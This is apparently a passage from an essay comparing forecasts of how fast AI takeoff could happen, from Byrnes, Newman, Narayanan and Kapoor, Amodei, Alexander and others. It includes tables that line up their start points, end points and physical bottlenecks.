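The same month, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, also allowed for steps missing from the model that might have to happen one after another. He did this by giving each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for takeoff. All these forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose.

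### A sudden takeoff without self-improvement

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks forecasts like these describe the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a method that works more like the human brain.

Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. The cortex repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and he thinks it runs a single general learning method. The design has to be fairly simple, because it fits in our genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain.

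Language models quickly reach a useful level by imitating human text, but Byrnes expects them to struggle to go much beyond what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It was hard to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, but little extra work then took it far beyond any human. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to look useless for a long time, and expects researchers to have done most of the difficult work by the time it does anything impressive.

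He guesses that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years, whereas AI 2027 puts the same gap at millions. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years without AI help, so takeoff could be sudden even without self-improvement. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would take the AI from irrelevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

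Byrnes expects experiments to cause little delay because they would need so little computing power. He thinks one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI at human speed. If one card needed 20 years to learn what a person learns in 20 years, about 520 cards sharing the work perfectly could do it in two weeks, which is roughly the training time he expects. A data centre with 100,000 such cards could run almost 200 of these two-week experiments at once.

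He also thinks AI will need less practice in the physical world than Reed expects. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours without having their brain redesigned, and an AI that learns the same way could too.

Byrnes discusses an objection he associates with Paul Christiano, that if such a powerful and profitable method existed, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that people could have had years earlier. Another objection is that developers would use more chips or more copies to make up for an early version's weaknesses, so its abilities would grow gradually. Byrnes replies that gradual growth requires an obstacle that keeps an impressive AI from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of such an obstacle.

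That is weak evidence, because nobody has built this kind of AI and its obstacles may not be visible yet. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not how many experiments people would need to find it or to improve it once it worked. Byrnes also expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that AI already does 26% of its research and development. But his argument does show that a takeoff can be sudden even if it doesn't come soon. He thinks human-level AI of this kind is probably five to 25 years away.

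### Loops that fade and tests that take years

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman expects progress to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. He mainly argues that AI would become able to do the research just as the research got harder. Human-written text would no longer be enough to train on, because the AI would already be about as good as the people who wrote it. The easy improvements would be gone, and its developer would still be short of chips for experiments.

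Newman could imagine the pace of progress doubling for several years, or AI researchers only maintaining the existing pace. At double the pace, five years would bring ten years' progress, which is slower than three years' progress in one. He didn't rule out a faster takeoff once AI was clearly better than the best researchers.

The first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so no one can tell from the shape alone where progress will flatten. Newman also thought self-improvement would have little effect while AI depended on human data, but companies now train models extensively on the models' own successful attempts.

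In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around the motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing adds further delay. A self-driving car company can expand only as fast as it shows that its cars are safe, and it needs the experience from each expansion to prepare for the next.

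This argument is strong for hospitals, factories and roads, but weaker for research inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on the day it finishes training. For the argument to show that this research will be slow too, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to be right that the most valuable skills come only from experience in the outside world.

Amodei accepts that AI could become far more capable than people within a few years, but doubts that everything else would speed up equally. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when progress is also limited by other things, such as data, people's permission and the speed at which cells grow. He expects these limits to hold AI back most at first. Later, AI would find ways round many of them, for example by inventing better laboratory methods, but not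 round the laws of physics.

He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years' progress in five to ten years, which would be about ten times faster than now. If even unlimited intelligence could not make it any faster, then by Amdahl's law about a tenth of the time biologists now take would be waiting that no AI could remove.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

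Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen one supposed limit after another disappear. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which researchers now do by running experiments.

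The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they predate much of the recent progress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how long takeoff would take.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Forecasters can expect the same events and still give different takeoff lengths, because they measure between different milestones. Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in January 2028 and replaces a company's programmers in July 2029. It does all AI research by July 2030, can do every cognitive task by October 2030, and becomes superintelligent in January 2031. Davidson's 2023 measure, which runs from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, would give a takeoff of 33 months. The AI Futures Project's measure, which runs from the replacement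 of programmers to superintelligence, would give 18 months. Counting from full automation of AI research to superintelligence would give six months.

The blogger Scott Alexander avoids some of this confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* by giving separate odds for several end points. He starts from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. The table shows his estimate for the time until AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, along with the other forecasts:

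| Forecaster | Start | End | Duration or probability | Computing and physical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 2.9 years, 80% range 0.8 to 12.5 | More and better chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | One year later | About 60% for over 3 years' progress, 20% for over 10 | Fixed chips, no physical experiments |
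| Lifland | AI replaces a company's programmers | Superintelligence | Median 2 years | More chips, and some help from automated factories |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | AI beats top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 | No detailed model, but chip shortages could cause delay |
| Byrnes | A new kind of AI still seems irrelevant | Superintelligence | 0 to 2 years | Very few chips |
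| Newman | AI matches top AI researchers | None given | Perhaps several years of doubled progress | Chips limit experiments |
| Amodei | AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners | 50 to 100 years' progress in biology | 5 to 10 years | Laboratory work and medical trials |

Davidson and Houlden's 60% is the chance of a certain amount of progress in a year, not the chance that takeoff lasts a year. The 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated is the time until progress is ten times as fast. Comparing forecasts properly requires running them to the same end point. Forethought made one rough attempt at this and found about a 20% chance, under its own model, of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

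### When AI improves and when the world changes

People debating takeoff often conflate when AI's abilities take off with when the physical world changes. In Alexander's median forecasts, AI passes the top geniuses within four years of being able to do most knowledge jobs, but takes ten years to do even half of those jobs in practice. Superhuman AI would then exist before companies had finished adopting ordinary AI, so Forethought's three years of progress in one year and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of slow adoption could both come true.

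Alexander also gives odds for a much harder end point, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. His median rises from four years to ten, and his 75% figure from ten years to 50. The times are longer partly because the AI has to be more capable. But he also thinks people normally have to work with one level of technology for a while before they can find the next, and AI may face the same delay.

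AI 2027 describes an explosion in AI abilities during 2027, followed by an industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029. Lifland told AXRP that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing of the industrial explosion. Two years looks fast compared with Binder's estimate that electricity generation alone would take about four years to double after full automation.

Most of these forecasters don't say how their answers would change if superintelligence itself required physical experiments. The table below gives a rough idea. For Lifland, Byrnes, and Davidson and Houlden, it adds 18 months, about what a perfect designer would need to get one new AI chip from an existing factory into a data centre. It assumes that the wait comes on top of the digital work:

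| Forecaster | AI ability alone | With the physical step | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Within a year | About 3 years | The scenario's industrial explosion |
| Alexander | Median 4 years | Median 10 years | His harder end point |
| Lifland | Median 2 years | Median 3.5 years | 18 months added |
| Byrnes | 0 to 2 years | 1.5 to 3.5 years | 18 months added |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% for over 3 years' progress in one | About 0% | No new chip arrives within the year |

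The added delay changes the shortest forecasts most in proportion. Byrnes would reject the delay because he thinks existing chips are more than enough. Davidson and Houlden's figure falls to zero only if every route to three years of progress needs the new chip. In the constructed calendar, too, a wait for chips hardly mattered if the company could keep improving its AI while it waited. Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't change, because it already includes laboratory work and trials.

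Physical processes can also make takeoff shorter. Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder, and he raised it to 60%, largely because the model left out AI that designs better chips and runs the factories that make them. He thought the extra chips could still get AI to superintelligence in that time if better software alone weren't enough. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%, because new hardware takes so long to arrive.

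Halstead makes a similar adjustment, but measures takeoff only until AI matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He gives each simulation an equal chance of a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit or no limit. At least half of his simulated takeoffs must therefore end within five years, however slowly the software improves. If AI were much worse at running chip factories than at writing software, those limits would be too short.
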